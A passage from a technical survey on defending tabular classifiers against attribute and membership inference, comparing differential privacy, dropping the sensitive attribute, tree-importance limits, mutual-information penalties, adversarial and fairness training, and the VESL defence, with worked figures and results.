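On Census19, private training left test accuracy unchanged at 86% but didn't weaken the attack. Across nine settings, including the tests with skewed auxiliary data, the attack's PPV rose in seven and stayed the same in two. Most of the increases were within the variation between runs. The largest was from 0.64 to 0.82, with 50 records from the most populous areas.

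The increase may be real, because the average correlation between the ten chosen neurons and the sensitive value also rose, from 0.29 to 0.38. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise caused this by accident. Another possibility is that clipping and noise push a network away from the details of individual records and towards broad patterns, which the attack relies on.

On Texas-100X, private training reduced the network's training accuracy from 61% to 30% and its test accuracy from 46% to 30%. This removed the overfitting, as it should, but the attack's PPV for inferring patients' ethnicity changed by no more than the usual variation between runs.

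Against the private Census19 network, the attack's PPV was 0.88 for members and 0.89 for non-members.

### Removing the most vulnerable people

A model's owner might instead run the attack, find the people it exposes and delete their records before retraining. This protects those people more strongly than any privacy budget would, because the new model doesn't depend on their records at all.

Removing vulnerable people's records and retraining the model didn't help much either. In the test described earlier, about 23 of the 39 Texas-100X patients stayed vulnerable. On Census19, Jayaraman and Evans removed an average of three people per run, and about two stayed vulnerable. With 500 auxiliary records, the attack's overall PPV rose only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54 on Texas-100X and from 0.82 to 0.85 on Census19.

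Differential privacy limits the influence of each person's record, so it can't be expected to protect someone who would be exposed even if their record were left out of the training data. Deleting records one group at a time may also go on indefinitely, because retraining can expose people who were safe before.

### Private training and explanations

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested differentially private training against attacks on explanations. The 128 attacks covered four datasets, four kinds of explanation, two sensitive attributes and four privacy budgets from 0.01 to 5. Private training lowered the attack's success in 44% of cases and raised it in the rest. Stricter budgets worked no better than looser ones.

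This is unsurprising because the people under attack came from the test set, and differential privacy's guarantee covers only people whose records were used to train the model. The attacker also saw an explanation computed from each person's real record, which included the sensitive attribute. With Integrated Gradients, one of the methods tested, the sign of a column's contribution can reveal a yes-or-no attribute, however the owner trained the model.

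The private models were also close to useless. On Adult, accuracy fell from 84.6% to between 73.7% and 76.1%, while always predicting the lower income class would give 75.9%. COMPAS and the hospital dataset show the same pattern. The attack could therefore succeed against models that had learned almost nothing.

Adding noise to the explanations themselves worked far better. It reduced the attack's success in 119 of 128 cases, and at best brought the success rate close to that of random guessing.

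### Tabular foundation models

Since 2023, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL have changed what "training data" means for tabular classifiers. These models are pretrained on millions of simulated tables. To classify a new row, the owner supplies it along with labelled records as context, and the model predicts the class in one pass without changing its weights.

The owner therefore has to keep the context records, or unprotected representations of them, wherever the model runs. An attacker with white-box access to such a system could potentially read the records directly, without having to infer anything.

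Black-box attackers can find out whose records are in the context. In *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who saw only confidence scores identified 9.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and an attacker who could also add records to the context identified 75.4%. Alrawajfeh and colleagues attacked recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL on a dataset of maternal health records. For the most exposed record, the attack was right nearly 100% of the time.

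Clipping gradients is no use here, because the owner never trains the weights. Both papers instead put a private substitute between the records and the predictions:

- **TabPATE** splits the records among several copies of the model, which vote on the classes of made-up rows. It adds noise to the votes and uses the made-up rows as the new context.
- **PrivTab**, from Alrawajfeh and colleagues, compresses the records into a noisy summary. It limits how much each record can contribute, and makes all later predictions from the summary.

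Across five small datasets, TabPFN had a balanced accuracy of 76.7% without protection. TabPATE reached 71.2% at ε = 10 but only 55.6% at ε = 1, and a privately trained neural network reached about 52% at either value of ε. On the dataset where Wahdany and colleagues tested membership inference, TabPATE reduced the attack to nearly random guessing even at ε = 10, where the formal limit allows an almost perfect attack.

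PrivTab's privacy budget is a number, μ. Telling whether a person's record is in the data must be at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. By the earlier formula for the best possible accuracy, a membership attack can be right at most 58% of the time for μ = 0.4 and 79% for μ = 1.6. On 33 datasets, PrivTab beat privately trained logistic regression and neural networks at strict and moderate budgets, though the neural networks caught up at loose ones. PrivTab took about ten milliseconds to fit a dataset, while they took minutes.

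Neither paper tests whether an attacker can fill in a missing column. Membership inference shows that the predictions depend on individual records, which must be true for memorisation to expose an attribute. It doesn't show that an attacker could tell a real record from a near-copy, which is where Zhao and colleagues' attacks failed. Protection against membership inference doesn't show that attributes are safe, either. A private summary that predicts income well has to preserve the link between income and marital status, and an attacker can look for that link by trying each status in turn.

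Some foundation models also learn from real tables, which could leave traces in their weights. Capano and Böhler (*Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, 2026) fine-tuned one such model on ten tasks and looked for signs that particular rows had been in the training data. They gave the model a context made of copies of one row, each with a different possible label, so that it could favour the right label only from memory. They found moderate signs of memorisation on eight tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67, but these largely disappeared under realistic training.

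That probe is close to an attribute inference attack on the column the model predicts. A tester could count how often the model predicts the true label for members and for non-members. For any other column, the three-run comparison works on these models as it does on ordinary classifiers. Repeating it takes little compute, since moving a person in or out of the context doesn't require retraining.

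Foundation models may also strengthen the baseline, because they are designed to predict well from few labelled records, where the neural imputer did badly in 2022. An attacker with 50 complete records can use TabPFN as an imputer by giving it those records with ethnicity as the label. If TabPFN imputes better than the neural imputer, part of the gain over the baseline in the 2022 tests would disappear.

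### When differential privacy is the right tool

Private training is most clearly justified when the attack works much better on members than on non-members. This is more likely when the dataset is small or the model fits its training data almost perfectly, as the decision tree trained on the steak survey does.

Another case is a dataset in which membership is itself the secret. If a model is trained only on data from patients at an HIV clinic, anyone who can tell that a person is in the training data learns their diagnosis. Imputing the diagnosis from age and job would reveal very little by comparison.

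Differential privacy also suits an owner who has promised people that contributing their records won't expose them, because its guarantee covers future attacks, while an attack test covers only those the tester thought of.

Choosing a privacy budget is harder. In 2019, Jayaraman and Evans tested private logistic regressions and neural networks and found that budgets loose enough to keep a model useful gave nearly meaningless guarantees, although the attacks available then extracted little information. PrivTab has since improved the trade-off between privacy and usefulness for small tables at strict budgets. An owner who uses a loose budget relies on measured attack results more than on the formal guarantee, and should repeat the member and non-member tests after private training.

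The owner should also check whether a person can have more than one row. The standard guarantee protects a single row, so a person with several rows gets less protection. Texas-100X comes from hospital discharge files, so a patient who was admitted three times may have three rows. A budget of 1 per row is then a budget of 3 for that patient, which raises the limit on the attacker's advantage from 0.46 to 0.91.

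## Training a model to reveal less about the attribute

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from revealing someone's marital status through general patterns. Other training-time defences try to weaken the link between the sensitive attribute and the model's outputs. Most reduce accuracy somewhat, so an owner should compare each with the simplest option, which is to train the model without the attribute.

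### Dropping the attribute

Removing the sensitive column before training defeats every attack that queries the model with each possible value. CSMIA and LOMIA can no longer compare the model's outputs for different values, and WCAI becomes ordinary imputation. The model also can't directly memorise people's marital status, because its training data doesn't contain it.

Removing the sensitive attribute from the training data can reduce accuracy only slightly. When Kabir and colleagues trained neural networks without it in 2026, test accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on Census19 and 2.5 on Adult, where the attribute was marital status, and by 3.9 on Texas-100X, where it was sex. Goldsteen and colleagues found that they could remove the question about X-rated films from their GSS model without making it less accurate. Researchers have used that column to demonstrate attribute inference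 since 2015, and a model owner could have prevented those attacks by deleting it.

This defence can fail because other columns often repeat the information in the deleted one. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) calls this redundant encoding. Aalmoes and colleagues removed race and sex from their models' inputs, but an attacker who saw only a person's predicted class could still infer sex from the census model with a balanced accuracy of 58%, and race from the COMPAS model with 62%. The census model predicted high incomes less often for women, so a prediction of high income suggested that the person was a man.

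An owner can also delete obvious proxies, such as the "relationship" column in Adult. But weak proxies such as age, occupation and working hours may each reveal a little about marital status and more in combination, and a model without any of them would predict income poorly. As explained earlier, the leak through proxies mainly helps attackers who lack some of the other columns or have few auxiliary records.

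The remaining defences are for models that need the attribute, as a warfarin model needs the genotype, or that still reveal too much about it when it is left out.

### Making a tree rely on the attribute less

Goldsteen and colleagues proposed a compromise for tree-based models, called privacy-guided training. The tree may still use the sensitive column, but it relies on that column less. They measure a column's importance by how well its splits separate the classes. Each split on the column adds

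(records reaching the split / all records) × (entropy before the split − average entropy after it)

Entropy measures how mixed the classes are. With two classes, it is 0 if all the records belong to one class and 1 if the classes are equally common. A split at the top of the tree that lowers entropy from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to the column's importance. The same reduction at a lower split, which only 500 of the 50,000 records reach, adds 0.002.

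The owner can lower a column's importance in three ways:

- Penalise its splits. A tree normally chooses the split that leaves the least entropy. The owner gives the sensitive column a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entropy of its splits by 1 + *w*. If marital status would leave an entropy of 0.60 and education 0.70, an ordinary tree chooses marital status. With a weight of 0.25, marital status scores 0.75 and the tree chooses education.
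- Allow splits on the column only below a certain depth, where they affect fewer records.
- Cap the number of splits on the column. The algorithm then grows the tree one level at a time, so that it doesn't use up all the allowed splits on one side.

The cap was the most reliable method. It worked on both of Goldsteen and colleagues' datasets for decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost, an early form of boosting. The other two methods each worked in three of these six combinations of dataset and model, and neither worked for random forests. The test was lenient, since a method passed if it worked for at least one column.

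Protecting several columns instead of one reduced accuracy only slightly in one test. On a dataset of nursery school applications in Slovenia, penalising six columns roughly halved their combined importance, from 0.51 to 0.24. The tree was 92.2% accurate, compared with 92.6% with only one column protected.

Goldsteen and colleagues tested whether this weakened attacks, using columns that they couldn't delete without a large loss of accuracy. One attacker saw the tree's prediction for each person's real record, and another also used the leaf counts. Both did worse as a column's importance fell.

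Two control experiments tested whether a less accurate model might leak less simply because it has learned less. The first reduced the importance of six other columns, which made the tree less accurate but left the attacked column as important as before. The attacks worked just as well. The second, described earlier, made the attacked column more important with little change in accuracy, and the attacks improved. The attacks' success therefore depended on the column's importance, not on the tree's overall accuracy.

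Importance may not be the whole explanation, though. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested trees that used the sensitive column at only one depth. Putting the column at the top produced the most accurate trees and made the attack much less successful, even though top splits usually have the highest importance. The test covered only one column of one dataset.

Goldsteen and colleagues attacked only single decision trees, so the benefit for boosted trees is unproven. An owner can try it with LightGBM's "feature_contri" setting, which multiplies the gain from every split on a chosen column by a number the owner picks. Setting the number to zero is equivalent to dropping the column. A number between zero and one leaves some of the leak in place, and the trees may also compensate by relying more on the column's proxies.

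### Penalising mutual information

Another approach is to limit how much the model's output reveals about the whole input record. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × I(*X*; *Ŷ*)

Here *X* is the input record, *Ŷ* is the model's output and I is their mutual information, which measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. A larger λ gives more weight to privacy. The mutual information can also be written as

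I(*X*; *Ŷ*) = H(*Ŷ*) − H(*Ŷ* | *X*)

where H(*Ŷ*) is the entropy of the outputs across the population, and H(*Ŷ* | *X*) is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the record. An ordinary model always gives the same output for the same record, so the second term is zero and the penalty depends only on how varied the outputs are.

The penalty can therefore damage a model. Suppose 25% of people are high earners and the model predicts "over" for 25%, which gives its outputs an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it predicts "over" for only 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, but the model misses at least three in five high earners. A strong enough penalty makes the model give everyone the same answer.

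The penalty also applies to the record as a whole, not specifically to the sensitive attribute. A two-class label carries at most one bit of information, but one bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no attribute completely. A model could therefore have low mutual information with the record and still expose marital status.

For decision trees, Wang and colleagues subtract λ × H(*Ŷ*) from the score of each candidate split. For neural networks, the exact quantity is too hard to compute, so they add randomness to a hidden layer and penalise the information the layer carries about the input. This also limits the information in the output, because the output is computed from that layer.

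Wang and colleagues compared their method with differential privacy on the warfarin regression, a decision tree trained on the steak survey, and several image classifiers. For models of similar quality, attacks were less successful against their method. On the steak survey, they also tried controlling the depth at which the tree uses the sensitive column. This simpler method protected the most accurate trees better than theirs did, and those are the trees an owner would most like to release. Under every defence, attacks were more successful against better models. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the attacks with imputation, so the results don't show how much of the model's own contribution to the attacks' success the penalty removed.

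Kabir and colleagues tested a narrower version in 2026, called selective mutual information regularisation (SMIR). It penalises only information about the sensitive attribute, and only for the records that AttriVET marks as vulnerable. SMIR reduced the accuracy of CSMIA and LOMIA to about 50%, the same as random guessing. But the models' test accuracy also fell to 50% on Census19 and Texas-100X, where the two classes were equally common, making the models useless. On Adult, it fell to 76%, about what a model would get by always predicting the lower income class. Kabir and colleagues report that weaker penalties didn't stop the attacks, so they apparently found no setting that stopped the attacks and kept the models useful.

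### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training removes information about the sensitive attribute by making the model compete with an attacker. One network, *f*, turns each record into an internal representation. A second network, *h*, uses it to predict the person's class, and a third, *a*, uses it to guess the sensitive attribute. Zhao and colleagues write the objective in their 2019 paper as

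min over *f* and *h*, max over *a*: task loss − λ × attacker's loss

The attacker adjusts *a* to minimize its own loss, which makes the whole expression larger. The owner adjusts *f* and *h* to make the expression smaller, either by predicting the class better or by making the attacker do worse. In practice, the attacker and the owner take turns making these adjustments.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the task loss is 0.45 and the attacker's loss is 0.60, so the objective is 0.15. A change to *f* raises the task loss to 0.48 and the attacker's loss to 0.69, which is the loss from guessing 50:50 about a yes-or-no attribute. The objective falls to about 0.135, so the owner accepts a slightly worse income model in return for hiding marital status.

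Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on two datasets and concluded that adversarial training gave the best trade-off between accuracy and privacy. They also proved a guarantee that covers every attacker who sees only the representation. If H is the entropy of the attribute that remains after seeing the representation, any such attacker is wrong at least

H / (2 log₂(6/H))

of the time. This is a loose guarantee. If the attribute is evenly split and the representation reveals nothing about it, H is 1 and every attacker is wrong half the time, but the formula promises an error rate of only 19%. The proof also assumes that the attacker has no other clues about the attribute. Someone who knows the ward manager's age and job can still impute her marital status from those.

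### Why the opponent can't be a boosted attacker

The owner can't use boosted trees as the opponent in this kind of training. The training algorithm improves *f* using the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the representation. A tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so this gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to change *f*. Gradient-based inversion has the same problem.

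The owner can train the model against a small neural network or a logistic regression instead of a boosted attacker, then test the finished model with a boosted one. The test matters because training may make the attribute harder for the first attacker to infer without making it much harder for others.

The target model can be a set of boosted trees, as long as the loss of the attacker the owner trains it against has a usable gradient with respect to the model's score. Each new tree normally fits the model's residual. The owner adds λ times the attacker's gradient to that residual, so that the next tree both corrects the model's errors and makes the attribute harder to infer.

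### The least accuracy an owner must give up

If the class and the attribute are related, no training method can hide the attribute completely and still predict the class perfectly. Zhao and colleagues prove this using a distance between distributions, but simple arithmetic gives a similar result for predicted classes.

Suppose 40% of married people and 16% of unmarried people earn over $90,000. To reveal nothing about marital status, the model must predict "over" for the same share of both groups. If that share is 40%, it must be wrong about at least 24% of unmarried people. If it is 16%, the model must be wrong about at least 24% of married people. Any share in between divides the same 24 points between the two groups. In general,

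error rate for married + error rate for unmarried ≥ |0.40 − 0.16|

so the average of the two error rates is at least 12%. A model that already makes more errors than this may lose much less than 12 points of accuracy, because the bound limits its total errors and not the extra ones.

### Fairness constraints

Researchers on algorithmic fairness call equal prediction rates demographic parity. The gap between two groups' rates is also a direct measure of what a predicted class reveals. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only the label can reach a balanced accuracy of at most

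½ × (1 + demographic parity gap)

This is the total variation ceiling from earlier, applied to an output with two values. If a model predicts "over" for 30% of men and 14% of women, the gap is 0.16. An attacker who guesses "man" for "over" and "woman" for "under" is correct for 30% of men and 86% of women, an average of 58%.

The formula and the arithmetic above also apply to a partial defence. If the owner of the income model allows a gap of 0.10 between married and unmarried people, the attacker can reach 55%, and the minimum average error falls from 12% to 7%. Each point of balanced accuracy that the owner allows the attacker lowers the minimum error by one point.

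Predicting each label at the same rate for men and women doesn't hide the attribute if the service also returns confidence scores. A model might predict "over" for a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women, but with scores near 0.9 for those men and near 0.6 for those women. An attacker who sees only the scores can do better than guess unless the whole distribution of scores is the same for both groups.

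Aalmoes and colleagues tested both cases on models that did not take race or sex as inputs. For labels, they trained several classifiers and picked one at random for each prediction. For scores, they used adversarial training. Both defences brought attack accuracy close to 50%. Random selection reduced the model's accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on MEPS, and adversarial training also caused a significant loss. The defences still worked when they trained models on census data from Alabama and gave attackers auxiliary data from other states.

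### Equalized odds

Equalized odds, a different fairness standard, requires the model to have the same error rates in each group among people with the same true class. Suppose the model predicts "over" for 80% of actual high earners and 10% of everyone else, whether they are married or not. With the shares above, it predicts "over" for 38% of married people and 21% of unmarried people. The gap is 0.17, so an attacker who sees the label can still reach about 58%. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that equalized odds reduces the attack to guessing only if the true class is unrelated to the attribute or the model is useless.

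Equalized odds helps against an attacker who already knows the person's true class and nothing else. Among actual high earners, the model predicts "over" equally often for married and unmarried people, so the prediction adds no information about marital status. An owner who measures the attack's gain over imputation that uses the true class may therefore find equalized odds more useful than its effect on the raw attack score suggests.

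Equalized odds can also make it harder for an attacker to infer the make-up of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women, though this doesn't hide the sex of any one person. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026), fine-tuning a census income model with a penalty for unequal odds cut the attacker's accuracy gap from about 15% to under 4%.

### When fairness training doesn't help

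Kabir and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz found fairness constraints ineffective against attribute inference. This seems to contradict Aalmoes and colleagues, but the two groups may have tested different attacks.

Demographic parity applies to groups and doesn't restrict how the model responds when an attacker changes one person's record. If married people tend to have other characteristics that go with high incomes, a model that takes marital status as an input can equalise the prediction rates by raising unmarried people's scores. It might give one customer a score of 0.45 with "married" filled in and 0.60 with "not married". An attacker who has seen the customer's real score of 0.60 then knows the customer is unmarried, even though the model satisfies demographic parity. Aalmoes and colleagues' models didn't take the attribute as an input, so this attack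 was impossible.

Fairness training can also make a model's predictions reveal less about the attribute while barely changing what its internals reveal. Tian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether people in photographs were smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Fairness training lowered the score of an attack on the predictions from 56.5% to 47.5%, but that of an attack on the embeddings only from 83.4% to 82.9%. These figures come from images and may not carry over to tables, but an owner who plans to release a model's internals should test them separately from its predictions.

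Replacing a model with one trained for fairness can create a new leak. Fairness training changes the scores of different groups in different ways, and Tian and colleagues found that an attacker who compares the old and new models' outputs can infer the attribute more accurately than from either model alone. An attacker could get both sets of outputs by recording a service's predictions before and after an update.

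Attackers may also guess the attribute better if they know which fairness rule the owner used. Aalmoes and colleagues cite work by Ferry and others in which attackers do this, but think few owners would reveal such details. Membership inference is a further concern for tree models, because Chang and Shokri, cited by Tian and colleagues, found that fairness training made decision trees more vulnerable to it.

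### How VESL works

Vulnerability Estimation-driven Subspace Learning (VESL), which Kabir and colleagues published in 2026, changes the training data so that the model has less reason to associate the attribute with the class. It works as follows:

1. Use AttriVET to divide the training records into vulnerable and safe ones.
2. For each value of the attribute, split the larger of these two sets into five parts. Add an equal number of records from the smaller set to each part, reusing records where necessary.
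3. Train one network on each of the five resulting subsets, with the same starting weights, and average their final weights to get one model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until there are five averaged models.
5. Answer each query by a majority vote of the five models or by picking one of them at random.

Balancing the two sets largely removes the correlation between the attribute and the class. In Kabir and colleagues' version of Census19, most of the vulnerable records belong to married high earners and single low earners, who share their marital status with most of the people around them. The safe records mostly belong to the exceptions, married low earners and single high earners. Once there are as many exceptions as typical cases, marital status alone is no longer useful for predicting income.

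In 2025, Kabir and colleagues proposed a related defence that balances this correlation across groups. This leaves an attacker with no especially vulnerable group to target, but the model can still expose all groups equally.

The table shows how often the attacks guessed correctly before and after VESL, in percent.

| Attack and defence | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMIA, no defence | 69.8 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
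| LOMIA, VESL with majority vote | 35.1 | 65.8 | 55.3 |
| LOMIA, VESL with random choice | 36.3 | 62.9 | 52.4 |
| CSMIA, no defence | 66.4 | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| CSMIA, VESL with majority vote | 37.0 | 62.8 | 55.6 |
| CSMIA, VESL with random choice | 46.1 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Imputation | 65.8 | 66.3 | 69.0 |

Kabir and colleagues' conclusion that VESL always brings the attacks below imputation holds for accuracy but not for F1 score. On Adult, LOMIA's F1 score against the majority-vote version was 65.0, compared with 62.0 for imputation.

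### What happens when the attacker flips the guesses

The attack's 35.1% accuracy on Census19 shows that the model still reveals marital status, even though it looks like the best result in the table. Half of the people are married and half are single, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the attacker swaps every "married" prediction for "single" and vice versa, the accuracy becomes 64.9%.

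VESL therefore lowered the attack's accuracy by about five points, from 69.8% to 64.9%, rather than by 35. Kabir and colleagues recognise the problem and point out that the flipped attack still does slightly worse than imputation, which reaches 65.8%.

An attacker could easily work out which way to guess. Someone with 50 complete records could run the attack on them and would find it wrong more often than right about 98% of the time. An attacker model trained on auxiliary data would learn the direction automatically. Kabir and colleagues didn't test a model that learns from both auxiliary records and VESL's outputs, so an attacker might do better than 64.9%.

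The reversal probably comes from the balancing. Married people tend to be older, and older people tend to earn more. If the balanced data shows no overall link between marriage and income, married people must earn less than single people of the same age. A network trained on this data would be less confident in "high income" when the attacker fills in "married", which is the opposite of the pattern LOMIA relies on.

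The choice of baseline also makes it hard to judge the defence. As shown earlier, LOMIA did no better on the undefended Census19 model than guessing marital status from a person's true income class, so VESL had no gain over that baseline to remove.

VESL did reduce another kind of leak, from the predicted class alone. Kabir and colleagues report that, with the majority vote, the demographic parity gap on Census19 fell from 0.484 to 0.206. By the formula above, an attacker who sees only a person's predicted class could be right up to 74% of the time without the defence and 60% with it. This limit fell from 67% to 60% on Adult and from 78% to 62% on Texas-100X.

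The defence did less to stop attackers from picking out vulnerable people. Kabir and colleagues used NeighVE to select the quarter of Adult records with the largest angles. Against VESL with a majority vote, CSMIA inferred the attribute correctly for 74% of these records and LOMIA for 75%, compared with 63% and 66% across all records. Targeting raised each attack's accuracy by about 13 points without the defence, and by 12 points for CSMIA and nine for LOMIA with it.

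Another weakness of the random version is that an attacker can submit the same record many times until most or all of the five models have answered, then average the answers. This would remove much of the protection gained by choosing a model at random.

### VESL compared with dropping the attribute

Dropping the attribute gave more accurate models than VESL on all three datasets. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

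| Training method | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.4 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| Attribute dropped | 78.5 | 82.0 | 76.6 |
| VESL with majority vote | 76.4 | 79.1 | 76.1 |
| VESL with random choice | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.1 |

The advantage over the majority-vote version was about two points on Census19, three on Adult and half a point on Texas-100X. Dropping the attribute also makes CSMIA and LOMIA impossible and requires far less training, since VESL trains 25 networks. Kabir and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar and argue that owners can't always remove a sensitive attribute. That may be true, but on these datasets an owner would need a reason other than accuracy to keep the attribute. They don't report the demographic parity gap for models without the attribute, so VESL might still do better against an attacker who sees only the predictions.

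They also say that VESL models continue to learn from the attribute, but their evidence is inconsistent. Their text ranks marital status as the fourth most important Census19 column both with and without VESL, but their figures put it seventh without VESL and fifth with it, and its importance score rises from 0.016 to 0.029. For Adult, the figures for the two models are identical, which is probably a copying error. If the Census19 figures are right, the VESL model relied more on marital status than the original did, which would be consistent with a reversed association.

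### Re-testing the defended model

Testing a defended model requires a newly trained attacker. The old attacker learned how the original model's outputs relate to marital status, and the defence may have weakened that relationship, reversed it or moved it to a different part of the output. The tester should run the auxiliary records through the defended model, then train and tune the boosted attacker again on the new outputs. *Dikaios* (2022) recommends that model builders use attribute inference attacks to audit fairness training, and the same test works for any of these defences.

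The attacker should get everything a real attacker could see after release. This includes the activations or leaf values if the owner publishes the model, any explanations the service gives, and the old model's outputs if people could query it before the update.

The gain over imputation is still what matters, so the tester repeats the three-run comparison on the original model, the defended model and a model trained without the attribute. All three models should use the same training records, and the attacks should target the same people. The tester should report results separately for members and non-members, because a defence that reuses some records, as VESL does, could make the model memorise them.

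Most defences have a setting, such as λ or the number of splits, that trades accuracy for privacy. The tester should choose its value using one set of people and measure the final result on another.

This invented example continues the search for divorced people, in which the attacker flags 500 of 10,000 members. The imputer has the known columns and the true class.

| Model | Test accuracy | Imputation PPV | Attack PPV | Gain |
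|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 17 points |
| Adversarial training | 80% | 0.35 | 0.42 | 7 points |
| Attribute dropped | 82% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 6 points |

The standard error of each gain is about three points, so the test doesn't show which defence leaks less. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by four points and dropping the attribute lowers it by two, so the owner should drop the attribute. If the adversarial model had reduced the gain to zero, the owner would have to decide whether the extra protection justified losing another two points of accuracy.
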